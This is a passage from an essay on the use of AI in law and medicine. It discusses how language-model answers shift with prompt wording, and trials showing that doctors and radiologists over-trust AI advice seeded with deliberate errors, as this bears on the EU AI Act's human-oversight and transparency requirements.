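Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the question's wording. A judge could ask, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping?" or "Is installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping, or is it the installation of play equipment?" Each version might get a consistent answer in ten tries, but the two answers might differ. In 2025 Purushothama and colleagues tested models on questions of ordinary meaning and found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers also matched those of human participants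 only weakly to moderately. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, found in the same year that models' legal judgments depended heavily on the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model, and the method for turning the output into an answer.

Later models may be steadier, and people's answers to surveys also change with the wording. But survey answers at least come from the speakers whose usage is in question. A model's answer depends on their writing and also on what its developers rewarded, and a judge can't easily tell how much each contributed. I think Newsom's proposal is defensible if a judge uses the model to find uses of a word she hadn't thought of, and then checks them. It is much weaker if she counts the model's "yes" in favor of a reading, because she chose the question, and a different one might have produced a "no".

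### Whether overseers can do what the rules assume

Most of these rules depend on a person reading the output and rejecting it when it is wrong. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors do this, in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate outputs critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group got the advice unaltered, while the researchers put deliberate errors into the other group's advice on three of the cases.

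Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since half of the second group's advice was sound, the loss on the three faulty cases was presumably about twice as large. The doctors could ignore the advice and consult other sources.

The trial was small and used written cases, where doctors can't examine anyone. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show that doctors would have done better without any. But it poses a problem for Article 14, because knowing that they may rely on a system too much apparently doesn't stop people from doing so, and these doctors had more preparation than many overseers will get.

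Experience helps radiologists catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of these ratings were deliberately wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

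| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists know the BI-RADS scale well, so they presumably understood the suggestions. Their mistake was believing them too readily. Instructions like those Article 13 requires can prevent misreading, but they do little to prevent excessive trust, which is the more serious problem in a field where everybody knows what the output means.

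Hospitals could respond by having each radiologist record her own rating before seeing the system's, which would at least show when the two disagree. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to check whether human oversight meets the requirements of Article 14. A checklist can confirm that a doctor attended a course and that the system has a stop button. To find out whether she catches mistakes, someone would have to put a few errors into her work, as the researchers did, and count how many she misses. With real patients, a second person would have to remove each planted error before anyone acted on it.

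*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a proposal from the public-policy scholar Ben Green to move from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions. An institution would have to justify using a system and evaluate it beforehand, then submit it to democratic review and approval. This makes sense given the experiments, because a tired reader would no longer be the main safeguard. A hospital might find that its doctors miss half of a system's errors, and decide not to use it. But if the hospital does use the system, someone on the ward still has to read each summary, and can't tell from the evaluation whether that particular summary is wrong.
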